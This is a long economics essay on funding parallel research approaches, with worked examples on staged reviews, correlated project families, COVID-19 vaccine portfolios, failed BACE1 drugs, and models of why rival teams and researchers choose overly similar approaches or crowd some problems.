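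The reason is that the funder loses confidence in its favourite gradually. Suppose the right project succeeds once a year on average and the funder is 80 per cent sure which one it is. After about 17 months without a success, its confidence in the favourite has dropped to 50 per cent. It now considers the two projects equally likely to be right, which is when running both is most useful. If research is expensive and the funder is impatient, it should never run both, and should give up on research before the rival looks good enough to try alone.

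### Funding in stages

Research projects are usually reviewed before they end, so a funder can start several approaches together and stop paying for the ones that look worst along the way. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, describe such a strategy, in which a manager continues two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible. This keeps options open and gives the manager better information for making the choice. Nelson had recommended much the same strategy ten years earlier.

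How well this works depends on the review. Suppose each approach has an independent 20 per cent chance of working, and success is worth 100. The first year of an approach costs 1 and finishing it costs another 4. The funder starts ten approaches and after a year continues only those that look promising. In all three versions of the review below, four out of ten look promising on average.

| Plan | Expected cost | Chance that at least one works | Expected net benefit |
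|---|---|---|---|
| Fund ten to the end | 50 | 89% | 39.3 |
| Fund seven to the end (the best number without a review) | 35 | 79% | 44.0 |
| Start ten; 80% of working approaches and 30% of the others look promising | 26 | 83% | 56.5 |
| Start ten; 40% of both look promising | 26 | 57% | 30.6 |
| Start ten; 20% of working approaches and 45% of the others look promising | 26 | 34% | 7.5 |

A good review saves almost half the money and loses little, but a review that doesn't distinguish between the approaches is worse than none. The last row covers slow starters, where the approaches that would eventually work look poor early on, so the review cuts them.

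Early information may often be poor. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, found that a fairly slow rate of learning best explained the choices and outcomes in 21 real projects. If that is typical, funders should wait to cut approaches until they have learned more about them, even though each approach costs more the longer they keep it. The ranking of approaches can also change. Scherer notes that the methods of making bomb material changed rank several times between 1940 and 1943, and that the centrifuge, which the programme cancelled, later became the method that poorer countries preferred.

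The opposite mistake is to never stop any approach. In the example, a funder who starts ten approaches expecting to use a good review, but is then unwilling to stop any of them, gets 39.3 instead of 56.5.

*Solving Strategies in Parallel Research and Development* (Allen, 1965) found evidence that dropping an approach is difficult. It studied three pairs of projects in which two laboratories worked on the same problem, such as designing a large antenna for tracking spacecraft. Every week the lead engineers estimated how likely they were to choose each technical approach. In 31 cases the favourite approach lost its place, and the engineers took six or seven weeks on average to lower their estimate for it to zero. The longer an approach had been the favourite, the longer this took (a correlation of 0.54), but how strongly the engineers had favoured it made no difference.

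Allen's explanation was that engineers become committed to an approach and stop noticing evidence against it. That may be right, but an approach that has led for months has probably also passed more tests, which would make it reasonable to want more evidence before dropping it. The study looked at engineers choosing between designs, and a funder probably finds it even harder to drop an approach when that means closing a laboratory.

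A funder deciding whether to stop a project should compare the cost of finishing it with what finishing it would add. The money already spent doesn't matter. Suppose a project would pay 100 if it succeeded and cost 20 in total, the funder has spent 15, and the chance of success has fallen to 0.1. The project would not be worth starting today, because it would cost 20 for an expected benefit of 10. But finishing it costs only 5, so it is still worth finishing if nothing else has worked.

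Continuing the old project may not be the best next step, however. If the remaining work is a single step, Weitzman's formula applies to the remaining cost and gives a reservation value of 100 − 5/0.1 = 50. A new project with the same prize, a cost of 10 and a 0.3 chance of success has a reservation value of about 67. The funder should pause the old project, try the new one, and return to the old one only if the new one fails, provided the old team will still be available.

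Managers can pause an approach instead of keeping or cutting it. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, argues from the history of the atomic bomb that they can also combine approaches or add new ones partway through. An approach that is worse than another overall may still be worth keeping if it can do part of the other's job.

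## Measuring what similar approaches are worth together

The rule for how many approaches to fund at once assumed that they succeed or fail independently. When they share an idea that may be wrong, a funder who tries them one at a time can stop after a run of failures. A funder who runs them all at once can't learn from early failures, and so has to account for the chance that the shared idea is wrong before spending the money.

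### A family with one shared assumption

Call a group of approaches a family if none of them can work unless some shared assumption holds. Let s be the probability that it holds and p the overall chance that any one approach works. An approach never works when the assumption is false, so its chance when the assumption is true must be p/s. Suppose that in that case the approaches succeed or fail independently. All N of them then fail with probability (1 − p/s)^N, and the chance that at least one works is

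s[1 − (1 − p/s)^N].

The part in square brackets never exceeds 1, so the chance of success never exceeds s, however many approaches the funder pays for. The Nth approach adds p(1 − p/s)^(N−1). This is the formula for independent approaches with the second p replaced by p/s, so the additions shrink faster as N grows. Here are the results when each approach has a 0.2 chance of working.

| Chance that the shared assumption holds | Chance of success with five approaches | With twenty | What a sixth adds |
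|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent approaches) | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.066 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.026 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

If success is worth 100 and each approach costs 2, as before, the best number of independent approaches is 11. For a family whose assumption holds with probability 0.4, the best number is four, and the expected net benefit falls from 69.4 to 29.5.

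The funder may then do better to test the assumption first. If it is true, each approach has a 0.5 chance, and the funder should back five for an expected net benefit of 86.9. If it is false, the funder spends nothing more. Before the test, and leaving out its cost, this plan has an expected net benefit of 0.4 × 86.9 = 34.8. That is 5.3 more than the funder can expect without testing, so it is worth paying up to 5.3 for a quick and reliable test, which is more than the cost of two approaches.

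### Three answers for the same five approaches

If five approaches each have a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how they are related. If exactly one of them must be right, funding all five makes success certain. Each new approach adds its full 0.2, because it works only when all the others fail. Francetich gives the example of two treatments for a disease, one of which assumes that a virus causes it and the other that bacteria do. But if there is a 0.3 chance that the right approach isn't among the five, funding them all has only a 0.7 chance of success.

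The chance that at least one of the five approaches succeeds is 0.67 if they are independent, and 0.39 if they share an assumption that holds with probability 0.4.

The correlation between any two approaches is −0.25 in the first case, zero in the second and 0.375 in the third. Even the seemingly modest correlation in the third case reduces the chance of success by more than two-fifths.

The correlation alone also doesn't determine the chance of at least one success. Suppose there is a 0.375 chance that the five approaches are effectively the same, so that they all succeed or all fail, and that otherwise they are independent. Every pair again has a correlation of 0.375, but the chance of at least one success is 0.50 with five approaches and 0.69 with twenty, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 for the family.

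A funder therefore needs to know why its approaches are correlated. *Financing correlated drug development projects*, for example, links drugs through a single common factor. In such a model, a bad value of the factor lowers every drug's odds but not to zero, so adding drugs can bring the chance of at least one success as close to 100% as desired. The family model is appropriate when every approach in the group would fail if their shared assumption were false.

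Suppose the funder has the family of five, with s at 0.4, and money for one more approach. A sixth member would raise the chance that at least one approach works by 0.4 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.006. An independent approach from outside the family with a 0.1 chance of working, half the sixth member's chance, would raise it by about 0.061, roughly ten times as much. That figure is 0.1 multiplied by the 0.61 chance that the whole family fails.

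### Vaccines in 2020

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, used a layered version of this model to work out how many COVID-19 vaccine candidates a country should back before trials had finished. In their version of August 2020, a candidate succeeded only if four things were true:

- A vaccine against the virus was feasible at all (probability 0.9).
- The candidate's platform, meaning its general technology, worked (0.8 for established platforms, 0.6 for RNA and 0.4 for DNA).
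- Its subcategory within the platform worked (0.8).
- Nothing went wrong with the candidate itself (0.5 in phase 3 trials, 0.32 in phase 2, 0.23 in phase 1 and 0.14 before human trials).

The first condition limits any portfolio's chance of success to 0.9. Suppose a country already backs one RNA vaccine and one viral vector vaccine, an established type, both in phase 3. With these probabilities, the next candidate would add the following.

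| Next candidate | Chance that it works | What it adds to the chance of any success |
|---|---|---|
| A second RNA vaccine of the same subcategory, in phase 3 | 0.216 | 0.073 |
| A protein vaccine, in phase 2 | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| A DNA vaccine, in phase 1 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The protein vaccine should come next, although the second RNA vaccine is more likely to work.

*Operation Warp Speed Needs to Go to Warp 10* (Marginal Revolution, 2020), by a member of the team, argues for diverse candidates because if the first candidate from a platform fails, the second probably will too. That is true but slightly misleading, since the second would probably fail anyway. The case for diversity depends on how much the first candidate's failure lowers the others' chances of success. On the August figures, if the first RNA vaccine fails, the second's chance drops from 22 to 14 per cent, while the protein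 vaccine's barely changes.

Ahuja and colleagues found that the best portfolio had 27 vaccine candidates for the United States and 12 for Chile. The numbers are this high partly because several successes are better than one. When more factories are making working vaccines, people get vaccinated sooner.

They also reported that countries should back more candidates when correlation within subcategories is higher. I don't think their test shows this. They doubled the chance that a subcategory fails and halved the chance that an individual candidate fails, intending to keep each candidate's overall chance of success the same. But on the August figures, this raises a phase 3 candidate's chance by an eighth and roughly triples that of a candidate not yet in human trials. These better odds could account for much of the increase in the number of candidates to back. In the simple family model, more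 correlation means backing fewer members of each family, which leaves money for other families, so the total number backed could rise or fall.

By January 2021, only one heavily funded vaccine had definitely failed, and the team judged its model modestly pessimistic. That is weak evidence about the shared conditions, because all the candidates faced the same virus and one pandemic is therefore only one test of the 0.9.

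### From a list of projects to a score

The same reasoning gives a funder a way to compare proposals:

1. Name the problem, and write down what each approach needs to be true in order to work.
2. Group the approaches that share a need. One approach can belong to several groups, as the vaccines did.
3. Estimate how likely each shared need is to hold, and how likely each approach is to work if all its needs do.
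4. Fund the approach with the best chance for its cost. Then score every other candidate by its marginal contribution, the chance that it works and everything already chosen fails. Add the best one, score the rest again, and stop when no candidate is worth its cost.

According to Buzzacchi, projects tend to succeed or fail together when they need the same methods, body of knowledge or facilities. Risks specific to one team, such as its members' skills and health, are mostly separate from those of other teams.

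Experts can instead be asked how similar each pair of projects is. For *A Portfolio Approach to Accelerate Therapeutic Innovation in Ovarian Cancer* (2019), scientists and physicians rated pairs of projects as 10, 25, 75 or 90 per cent correlated. But the 25 projects in that portfolio make 300 pairs. A rating also doesn't record why two projects are alike, and the reason can affect what the projects are worth together as much as the rating does.

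Chade and Smith (2006) proved in *Simultaneous Search* that adding the best option one at a time finds the best portfolio when the options are independent and all cost the same. When the options are correlated, this method can miss the best portfolio. Suppose a virus and a bacterium are equally likely to be the cause of a disease. One treatment is certain to work if the cause is the virus, another is certain to work if it is the bacterium, and a third has a 0.6 chance of working either way. A funder using this method picks the third treatment first, and adding either of the others brings the chance of success to 0.8. With the first two treatments together, the chance would be 1. So the funder should finish by checking whether swapping a chosen option for another improves the portfolio.

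Correlation can also justify funding a modest approach. Suppose two ambitious approaches are worth 100 and 90, each with a 0.4 chance of success, and a modest one is worth 60, with an independent 0.5 chance. If the ambitious two are independent, they are the best pair, with an expected value of 61.6, compared with 58 for the first ambitious approach and the modest one. If they always succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing and the pair is worth 40, so the modest approach should replace the second. Nageeb Ali and Ran Shorrer study a similar problem in *Hedging When Applying*. They find that when rejection by one college makes rejection by more selective ones more likely, applicants should apply to both safe and ambitious colleges. Under earlier theories, applicants should not hedge this way, according to the American Economic Association's *Diversifying college applications* (2026).

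### Counting the wrong things

Counting project names, institutions or methods is easier than listing assumptions, but it can make a portfolio look far more diverse than it is. Merck, Janssen, Novartis, Eli Lilly with AstraZeneca, and Eisai with Biogen each tested an Alzheimer's drug that blocks BACE1, an enzyme the body uses to make the protein amyloid. These were five approaches by name or institution. All five failed in phase 3 trials within about two years, according to Alzforum's *New Data from Past BACE Inhibitor Trials Shed Light on Side Effects*, and researchers linked the whole class to cognitive deficits, loss of brain volume or both.

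Five failures alone wouldn't prove that the drugs shared a flaw, because five independent drugs, each with a 0.2 chance of success, would all fail about a third of the time. Stronger evidence comes from the review *Therapeutic Advances in Targeting the Amyloid-β Pathway for Alzheimer’s Disease*, which reports that the BACE1 drugs lowered amyloid, as intended, but that none helped patients. The flaw they shared was the assumption that lowering amyloid would help.

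Counting approaches by method can mislead in the same way. Companies have also tested drugs against γ-secretase, a second enzyme the body uses to make amyloid. These drugs use a different method, but they too can work only if making less amyloid helps patients. Separate teams may also have copied an assumption from a common source, and AI alignment techniques that look different may share failure modes.

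In *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, Conter and Ion (2025) looked for this pattern across all of drug development. They compared whether each drug was approved with the approval rate of other drugs aimed at the same biological target. When that rate was one percentage point higher, the drug's own chance of approval was 0.94 points higher, and the rate alone explained about a fifth of the variation in approvals.

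Some of this link probably comes from imitation. At least nine cancer drugs aimed at the proteins PD-1 and PD-L1 have won US approval, but many developers began work on such drugs only after early trials had shown that the target was sound. The success of their drugs was correlated with that of the first drugs because they had already seen those results. A funder choosing among drugs for one target before any had been tested would face less correlation than in these figures.

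### The price of being different

Unusual approaches often have worse odds, and Dasgupta and Maskin build this into one of their models. The more two projects differ, the less correlated their outcomes are, but the less likely each one is to work. Suppose each has a 0.4 chance of success when the two are identical, and this falls, slowly at first and then faster, to 0.1 when they are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 40 per cent for identical projects and only 19 per cent for independent ones. The best pair lies in between, with a correlation of about 0.65 and a 0.36 chance for each project, which gives a 44 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

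A funder can therefore pay too much for diversity. Once the family of five is funded, an outside approach with more than a 1 per cent chance of working adds more expected benefit than a sixth member of the family would. But if success is worth 100 and each approach costs 2, an outside approach needs a chance of about 3.3 per cent to be worth its cost. Ten independent outside approaches with a 0.5 per cent chance each would cost 20 and add only 3.0 to the expected benefit, while one with a 10 per cent chance would cost 2 and add 6.1. The choice can depend on whether an outside approach's chance is nearer to 1 per cent or 5 per cent, which is hard to judge when few people have tried it.

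## Why rivals working on one problem choose approaches that are too similar

A planner who controls two projects can accept slightly worse odds of success on each in return for two approaches that don't fail together. When two rival teams choose for themselves, each bears the worse odds of its own unusual project but receives only part of the benefit. Dasgupta and Maskin modeled this choice and concluded that the teams' projects would be too similar.

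Sociologists of science have long noticed that researchers often make the same discovery independently. Robert Merton called these cases multiples. Multiples show that researchers are too alike only if rivals produce more of them than a planner would, because a planner who runs two good projects would also sometimes see both succeed.

### Two teams on a line of projects

In the model, the available projects lie along a line from 0 to 1. The project at the midpoint is the most ordinary and the cheapest. Costs rise with distance from the midpoint, slowly at first and then faster. One team chooses from the upper half of the line and the other from the lower half. The closer together their projects are, the more correlated their results.

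Neither team knows in advance how good its result will be. The planner chooses the pair of projects that maximises the expected value of the better result minus the cost of both projects. The rivals choose at the same time, each knowing the other's possible rewards and costs. The team with the better result receives the full value of that result, and the other receives nothing. Dasgupta and Maskin look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither team would gain by changing only its own choice.

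Giving the winner the full value of its result rewards it for more than it added. If the two results are worth 100 and 90, society would have had 90 without the winner, so the winner adds 10 but receives 100. The overpayment always equals the value of the runner-up's result, so a winning team is overpaid most when its rival has also done well. This happens more often when the projects are similar.

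Dasgupta and Maskin explain the problem as an externality, an effect on others that whoever causes it has no reason to consider. When a team chooses an approach less like its rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed in the cases where the team fails. This benefits both the rival and society, which needs only one success. The team bears all the downsides of the change and receives nothing for this benefit, so it chooses an approach too similar to its rival's.

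### What the two propositions assume

Their Proposition 2 is that the rivals' projects are more correlated than the planner's. It requires some strong assumptions:

- As the projects move closer together, equal results become more likely, and results become less likely the further apart they are.
- Good and bad results are mirror images of each other, so a result near the top of the range is as likely as one equally near the bottom.
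- A team's choice doesn't affect the odds of its rival's results, only how the two sets of results go together.
- Both teams are indifferent to risk, have access to equivalent projects, and end up at equal distances from the midpoint.

The second assumption fits badly with the skewed payoffs that Scherer and Harhoff found. The proof doesn't cover such payoffs, though its conclusion may still hold for them.

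Proposition 3 extends this conclusion to projects that either succeed or fail. It assumes that unusual projects cost no more than ordinary ones but are less likely to work, with the chance of success highest at the midpoint and never above one half. The conclusion holds even if the winner receives only part of the benefit to society and the teams dislike risk. It also holds if the teams receive something when both succeed, provided that each would rather succeed alone.

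### Working out the gap

For a worked example of Proposition 3, let a project at position a succeed with probability

p(a) = 0.4 − (a − ½)².

The chance is 0.4 at the midpoint and 0.15 at either end. Being different lowers the chance slightly less here than in the earlier example, where it fell to 0.1.

Put the two projects at equal distances d from the midpoint. Each then succeeds with probability p = 0.4 − d². In Dasgupta and Maskin's formula the correlation is 1 minus the distance between the projects, or 1 − 2d. The odds are the same as if the projects shared a single fate with probability 1 − 2d and were otherwise independent. The chance that both succeed is therefore

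J = (1 − 2d)p + 2dp²,

and the chance that at least one succeeds is

2p − J = p + 2dp(1 − p).

Moving the projects apart lowers p but gives more weight to the second term. Replacing p with 0.4 − d² gives 0.4 + 0.48d − d² − 0.4d³ − 2d⁵. This is highest when 0.48 = 2d + 1.2d² + 10d⁴, which gives d ≈ 0.206. The planner should therefore choose projects at about 0.294 and 0.706.

Suppose a solution is worth 100 to society and the prize is also 100. A team that succeeds alone takes the whole prize, and if both succeed they take 50 each. If p₁ and p₂ are the two teams' chances of success and J is the chance that both succeed, the first team's expected income is 100p₁ − 50J, while the expected benefit to society is 100(p₁ + p₂ − J). The first team can't change p₂, which depends only on its rival's project. So it gives its own chance of success the same weight as a planner maximizing the benefit to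 society would, but gives only half as much weight to avoiding a double success.

To find where the rivals stop, consider a small step outward by the first team. Each unit of distance costs it 2d in its own chance of success. The step also makes a double success less likely, partly because the projects are less correlated and partly because the first team succeeds less often. When the chances p₁ and p₂ differ and the projects are a distance D apart, J is (1 − D)(p₁ + p₂)/2 + Dp₁p₂. Per unit of distance, J therefore falls by

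p(1 − p) + 2d[(1 − 2d)/2 + 2dp].

The planner stops when this reduction equals the loss of 2d, and a rival stops when half the reduction does. After some rearranging, the two conditions are

planner: p(1 − p) = d + 2d²(1 − 2p)

rivals: p(1 − p) = 3d + 2d²(1 − 2p).

The left side is the gain from lower correlation, and the right side is the remaining loss from worse odds. The rivals' condition has 3d where the planner's has d, so the rivals stop much sooner, when d is about 0.079.

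| | Both at the midpoint | Rivals | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.421 and 0.579 | 0.294 and 0.706 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Chance that each project works | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.358 |
| Chance that both work | 0.400 | 0.356 | 0.263 |
| Chance that at least one works | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.452 |
| Expected income of each team | 20.0 | 21.6 | 22.6 |

Each of the rivals' projects is more likely to work than either of the planner's, but the rivals are less likely to solve the problem. Anyone who judged the teams by their individual success rates would therefore prefer the worse pair. The rivals also produce more multiples, since both of their teams succeed 36 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the planner's.

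The loss in this example is modest. The rivals choose different approaches, and their improvement over two identical projects is about three-fifths of the planner's.

The teams would also each earn more with the planner's pair, but they can't stay there without an agreement. If the first team moves from 0.706 to about 0.575, its expected income rises from 22.6 to 23.9, while its rival's falls from 22.6 to 20.3 and the total falls by 1. The rival then has the same reason to move inward, and they end up with 21.6 each.

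### What a double success pays

The gap depends on what a team receives when its rival also succeeds. Suppose each team receives a share s of the prize of 100 when both succeed, so its expected income is 100[p₁ − (1 − s)J]. The same method gives the following results.

| Each team's payment if both succeed | Correlation | Chance that each project works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
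| 100 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.394 | 0.431 |
| 25 | 0.73 | 0.381 | 0.446 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.358 | 0.452 |

If neither team is paid when both succeed, the rivals choose the same pair of projects as the planner. A team's expected income is then 100(p₁ − J), the prize multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and its rival fails. That chance is also how much the team adds to the probability that at least one team succeeds. If each team instead receives the full prize for any success, it ignores its rival and takes the project with the best odds, so both choose the midpoint.

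In the success-or-failure case, then, paying teams less for a double success brings more diversity. The bias toward similarity comes from paying a team for a success that its rival has also achieved, so blaming it on harsh competition is too simple. Proposition 3 assumes that a double success pays something, so it doesn't cover the last row.

Some markets come close to that row. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) describes an earlier model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in which firms sell identical goods and undercut each other until nobody makes a profit. A firm gains from finding a cheaper production method only if no other firm finds it. Sah and Stiglitz showed that the total number of research projects in such a market doesn't depend on the number of firms. Farrell and colleagues found that this isn't true when competition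 is less fierce.

### When being different costs nothing

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, also studied a winner-takes-all race in which firms choose how correlated their projects are. They found that neither society nor the firms have any preference for correlation as such, which seems to contradict Dasgupta and Maskin's result.

Dasgupta and Maskin's result differs from Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's because they assume that unusual projects cost more. They point out that if moving apart only lowered the correlation between projects, it would benefit both the firms and society, and every firm would move as far apart from the others as possible, as in Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's paper. Dasgupta and Maskin added the higher costs to give firms a reason to stay close.

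The example above gives the same answer if every project has a 0.4 chance of success, wherever it lies on the line. A team's expected income is then 40 − 50J, so both the team and the planner want J to be as small as possible. The projects end up at opposite ends of the line, where they are independent, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

Whether rivals choose approaches that are too similar therefore depends on whether choosing a different one has drawbacks. In research it often does, since an unusual approach may need new equipment or rest on less tested ideas. But where several approaches look equally promising and cost the same, these models give no reason to expect rivals to crowd into a few of them.

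### When only one approach can work

In *The road not taken*, Letina (2016) changed the setting more. Exactly one of many approaches will work. Each is equally likely to be the right one, and they differ only in cost. Each firm can fund as many as it likes. There are no patents, so every firm that funded the right approach gets the innovation, and the other firms can no longer compete.

Suppose there are 100 approaches, costing 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1. Two firms each earn 30 today. If only one gets the innovation, it earns 90 and the other earns nothing. If both get it, each still earns 30.

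Funding an approach that the rival is not funding raises a firm's expected profit by 0.01 × (90 − 30) = 0.60. Funding one that the rival is also funding raises it by 0.01 × (30 − 0) = 0.30, because the firm would otherwise be driven out of the market if that approach were right. Both firms therefore fund the cheapest 30 approaches, only one firm funds each of the next 30, and neither funds the other 40. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) finds the same pattern in a model with two firms.

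Sixty approaches may be too few or too many, depending on how much society gains from the innovation. A sole innovator gains 60, its rival loses 30, and buyers may gain too. Leaving aside the benefit of having two sellers, society gains 80 if buyers gain 50, and the firms should try 80 approaches between them. If buyers gain 30, 60 approaches is the right number. If buyers gain 10, society gains 40, and the firms are trying 20 approaches too many.

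Letina found that the variety of approaches can likewise be too low, right or too high in the general model. It is always too low in a large class of models where firms sell identical goods and look for cheaper ways to make them. Duplication has some value in Letina's model, unlike in Dasgupta and Maskin's, because two firms with the same innovation compete and charge buyers less.

Patents can also lead to too much variety. Farrell and colleagues showed that this may happen when the first firm to reach a research path shuts rivals out of it. A firm that already has a working method may then pursue a second one to keep it from a competitor, even though society gains little from having both.

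### One firm or several

If teams choose approaches that are too similar because they ignore their effect on each other, a single owner of all the teams should choose better. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025) tested this reasoning in *If You Had One Shot* with two families of approaches. The approaches in each family share an assumption, which holds with probability 0.5 for the first family and, independently, 0.4 for the second. If an assumption holds, each attempt based on it works half the time.

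One firm is already making an attempt in the first family. If a second firm joins it there, and the two share the prize of 100 when both succeed, the second firm can expect 18.75. It can expect only 17.5 in the other family, so it chooses the first. Its choice lowers the first firm's expected income from 22.5 to 18.75 and the chance of at least one success from 0.4 to 0.375. A single firm making both attempts would put one in each family, because the income lost on the first attempt would be its own.

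This version requires only a second family that is somewhat less promising than the first, not a line of projects or a special penalty for distance. But the result doesn't hold for every set of numbers. If a third firm enters the example, it can expect 15.8 in the second family and 14.6 in the first, so it chooses the second. The three rivals then have a 0.5 chance of at least one success, the highest possible with three attempts.

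Arora and colleagues also looked at 49,866 early drug projects. In markets where firms ran more projects each, the projects aimed at a wider range of biological targets. But the average firm started only 1.2 projects in a given market and year, so we can learn little from the data about what large programmes would do. Firms with a single project were more likely to introduce new targets, which is a reason not to leave all the work to a few large firms.

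In Letina's model, by contrast, mergers reduce variety or leave it unchanged. In the example with 100 approaches, a merged firm already earns at least 60 before it innovates. Innovating raises its earnings to 90, a gain of at most 30, so it funds at most 30 approaches, whereas the rivals funded 60.

The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed, while Letina lets firms decide how many to make. A single owner spreads a given number of attempts more widely than rivals would, but it may make fewer attempts because it faces no competition.

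Rivals can also crowd into the innovative approach. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that choose continuously between a traditional method and an innovative one that may or may not be good. If there are patents and one firm is better than the other at using a good new method, the firms duplicate too much effort on the innovative method, compared with what they would do as a cartel. If the firms are equally able, or there are no patents, their choices match the cartel's.

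### Too many teams, too much spending and too much risk

So far the number of teams has been fixed or small. Tandon (1983), in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, found that free entry can lead to too much duplication. The earlier example with independent approaches shows how. Each approach costs 2 and has a 0.2 chance of success, and a solution is worth 100, so the planner funds 11 approaches, for an expected net benefit of 69.4.

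If successful teams share the prize equally, a twelfth team adds only 1.7 to the expected benefit but can expect an income of 7.8, most of which comes at the expense of the other teams. New teams keep entering until there are 49, as long as each can expect at least the 2 it spends. Together they spend 98, which is nearly all of the expected benefit of almost exactly 100.

Rival teams can also spend too much, even when the number of teams is fixed. Suppose two independent teams can each buy any chance of success p at a cost of 100p², with a prize of 100 that they split if both succeed. Each rival chooses p = 0.4 and spends 16, while the planner would choose p = ⅓ and spend about 11 on each team. The rivals are more likely to solve the problem, with a chance of 0.64 instead of 0.56, but the expected net benefit is 32.0 instead of 33.3. Dasgupta and Maskin's Proposition 4 covers cases like this,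 where teams can pay for better results and those results are independent.

*Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves a more general version of this result for races to be first. The model allows any number of similar firms and many forms of cost, and each firm chooses how its chance of a breakthrough is spread over time. The firms make their breakthroughs earlier than a planner would want, because each values winning the whole patent prize, while the planner values only the time saved. The model assumes the firms' results are independent, so the proof doesn't show whether their approaches are too similar.

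Competition can also encourage too much risk. In an example from Dasgupta and Maskin, one team's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. The other team can choose the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6, with the same average. The winner again receives the value of its result.

The wider range raises the second team's expected income by about 0.28 and lowers its rival's by about 0.06. Society gains the difference, about 0.22, because it can ignore the worse result. Some extra risk therefore benefits everyone except the rival, but the team gains about a quarter more than society does. If the wider range cost an extra 0.25, the team would still choose it and society would lose.

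Economists disagree more about risk than about spending. Dasgupta and Maskin's Proposition 5 assumes that very good results are not too rare. de Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, found that when invention times are symmetrically distributed, rivals in a winner-takes-all race take at least as much risk as they should, and possibly too much. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found that rivals may take too much or too little risk, depending on how skewed the distribution is and how much people dislike risk. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, found that competition leads to too little risk, in a model where rivals still choose projects that are too correlated.

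The models give good reason to expect rivals to choose approaches that are too similar when only the best result counts, unusual approaches have worse odds or higher costs, and teams receive credit for successes that a rival would have achieved anyway. This bias can disappear if unusual approaches are no worse than ordinary ones, or if two teams that both succeed earn nothing. Even where the bias exists, a race may have too many teams and too much money. Dasgupta and Maskin left open whether rivals spend too much overall, because rivals may spend too much on winning and too little on unusual projects.

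## Why some research lines are crowded and others neglected

Rivals working on one problem may choose approaches that are too similar. When researchers choose between problems, too many may pursue some research lines and too few may pursue others. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show how this can happen even when whoever solves a problem first receives its full value to society. In their model, a fixed number of researchers choose among open problems whose values everyone knows.

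The simplest version has two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it. Two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. (Independent attempts would give 0.61, so part of their work is duplication.)

If both researchers work on the better problem, the expected benefit is ½ × 3 = 1.5. If they take one each, it is ⅜ × 3 + ⅜ × 1, which is also 1.5, so a planner would be indifferent. But the second researcher expects to earn 0.75 by joining the first on the better problem, half of the 1.5, and only 0.375 by taking the other. Joining adds only 0.375 to the expected benefit. The rest of the newcomer's income comes from the first researcher, whose expected income falls from 1.125 to 0.75.

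If the value of the lesser problem rises to 1.9, one researcher on each problem would give an expected benefit of 1.84. But the second researcher still chooses the better problem, because the expected gain there is 0.75, compared with 0.71 on the lesser one. Society then gets 1.5, or 18 per cent less than if the two had separated. A planner would separate them whenever the lesser problem is worth more than 1, but they separate by choice only when it is worth more than 2.

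### Average and marginal rewards

The same reasoning applies to any number of researchers. Let P(m) be the chance that m researchers solve a problem, and z its value. If each is equally likely to be the winner, each expects to earn

P(m)z/m,

the average reward on that research line. Researchers move to lines where the average is higher until it is equal everywhere. The planner instead compares marginal contributions to the expected benefit:

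P′(m)z.

Here P′(m) is the rate at which the chance of success rises with m. If each extra researcher adds less to that chance than the one before, a newcomer's marginal contribution is smaller than the average reward they receive, and the difference comes out of the rewards of the researchers already there.

In the standard model of a patent race, each researcher makes discoveries independently at a constant average rate, and a discovery is worth less the later it comes. Adjusted for this delay, P(m) is m/(m + k), where k is the interest rate divided by each researcher's rate of discovery. Suppose k is 10, and 40 researchers choose between a problem worth 100 and one worth 25. If the interest rate is 5 per cent, all 40 working on the same problem would take five years on average to solve it.

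| | Researchers' own choice | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the problem worth 100 | 38 | 30 |
| Researchers on the problem worth 25 | 2 | 10 |
| Average reward on each problem | 2.08 and 2.08 | 2.50 and 1.25 |
| Marginal contribution on each problem | 0.43 and 1.74 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Total expected benefit | 83.3 | 87.5 |

With 38 researchers on the better problem, one more person would add about four times as much on the other problem as on the better one. But nobody has a reason to move, because researchers can expect the same reward from either problem.

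The loss in this example is about 5 per cent. Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly estimated the loss for a whole field of problems whose values follow a Pareto distribution, so that a few are worth far more than the rest. They assumed that researchers stay where they are once someone solves their problem. The planner's allocation is then worth up to about 20 per cent more than the researchers' own, which means the researchers lose up to about 16 per cent of the possible value. The loss peaks when the values are very unequal, though not at the most extreme inequality, and shrinks slowly as they become more alike.

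### When the bias disappears

The gap between average and marginal rewards does no harm if it is the same proportion of the reward on every line. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that this happens when P(m) = Am^θ, where A and θ are constants. The marginal contribution is then always θ times the average reward, so researchers who equalise average rewards across lines also equalise marginal contributions.

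If θ is ½, for example, quadrupling the number of researchers on a problem always doubles the chance of solving it. Both the researchers and the planner would then put 16 times as many people on a problem worth four times as much as the other. Out of 40 researchers, about 38 would work on the more valuable problem and 2 on the other, the same split that was a mistake in the table.

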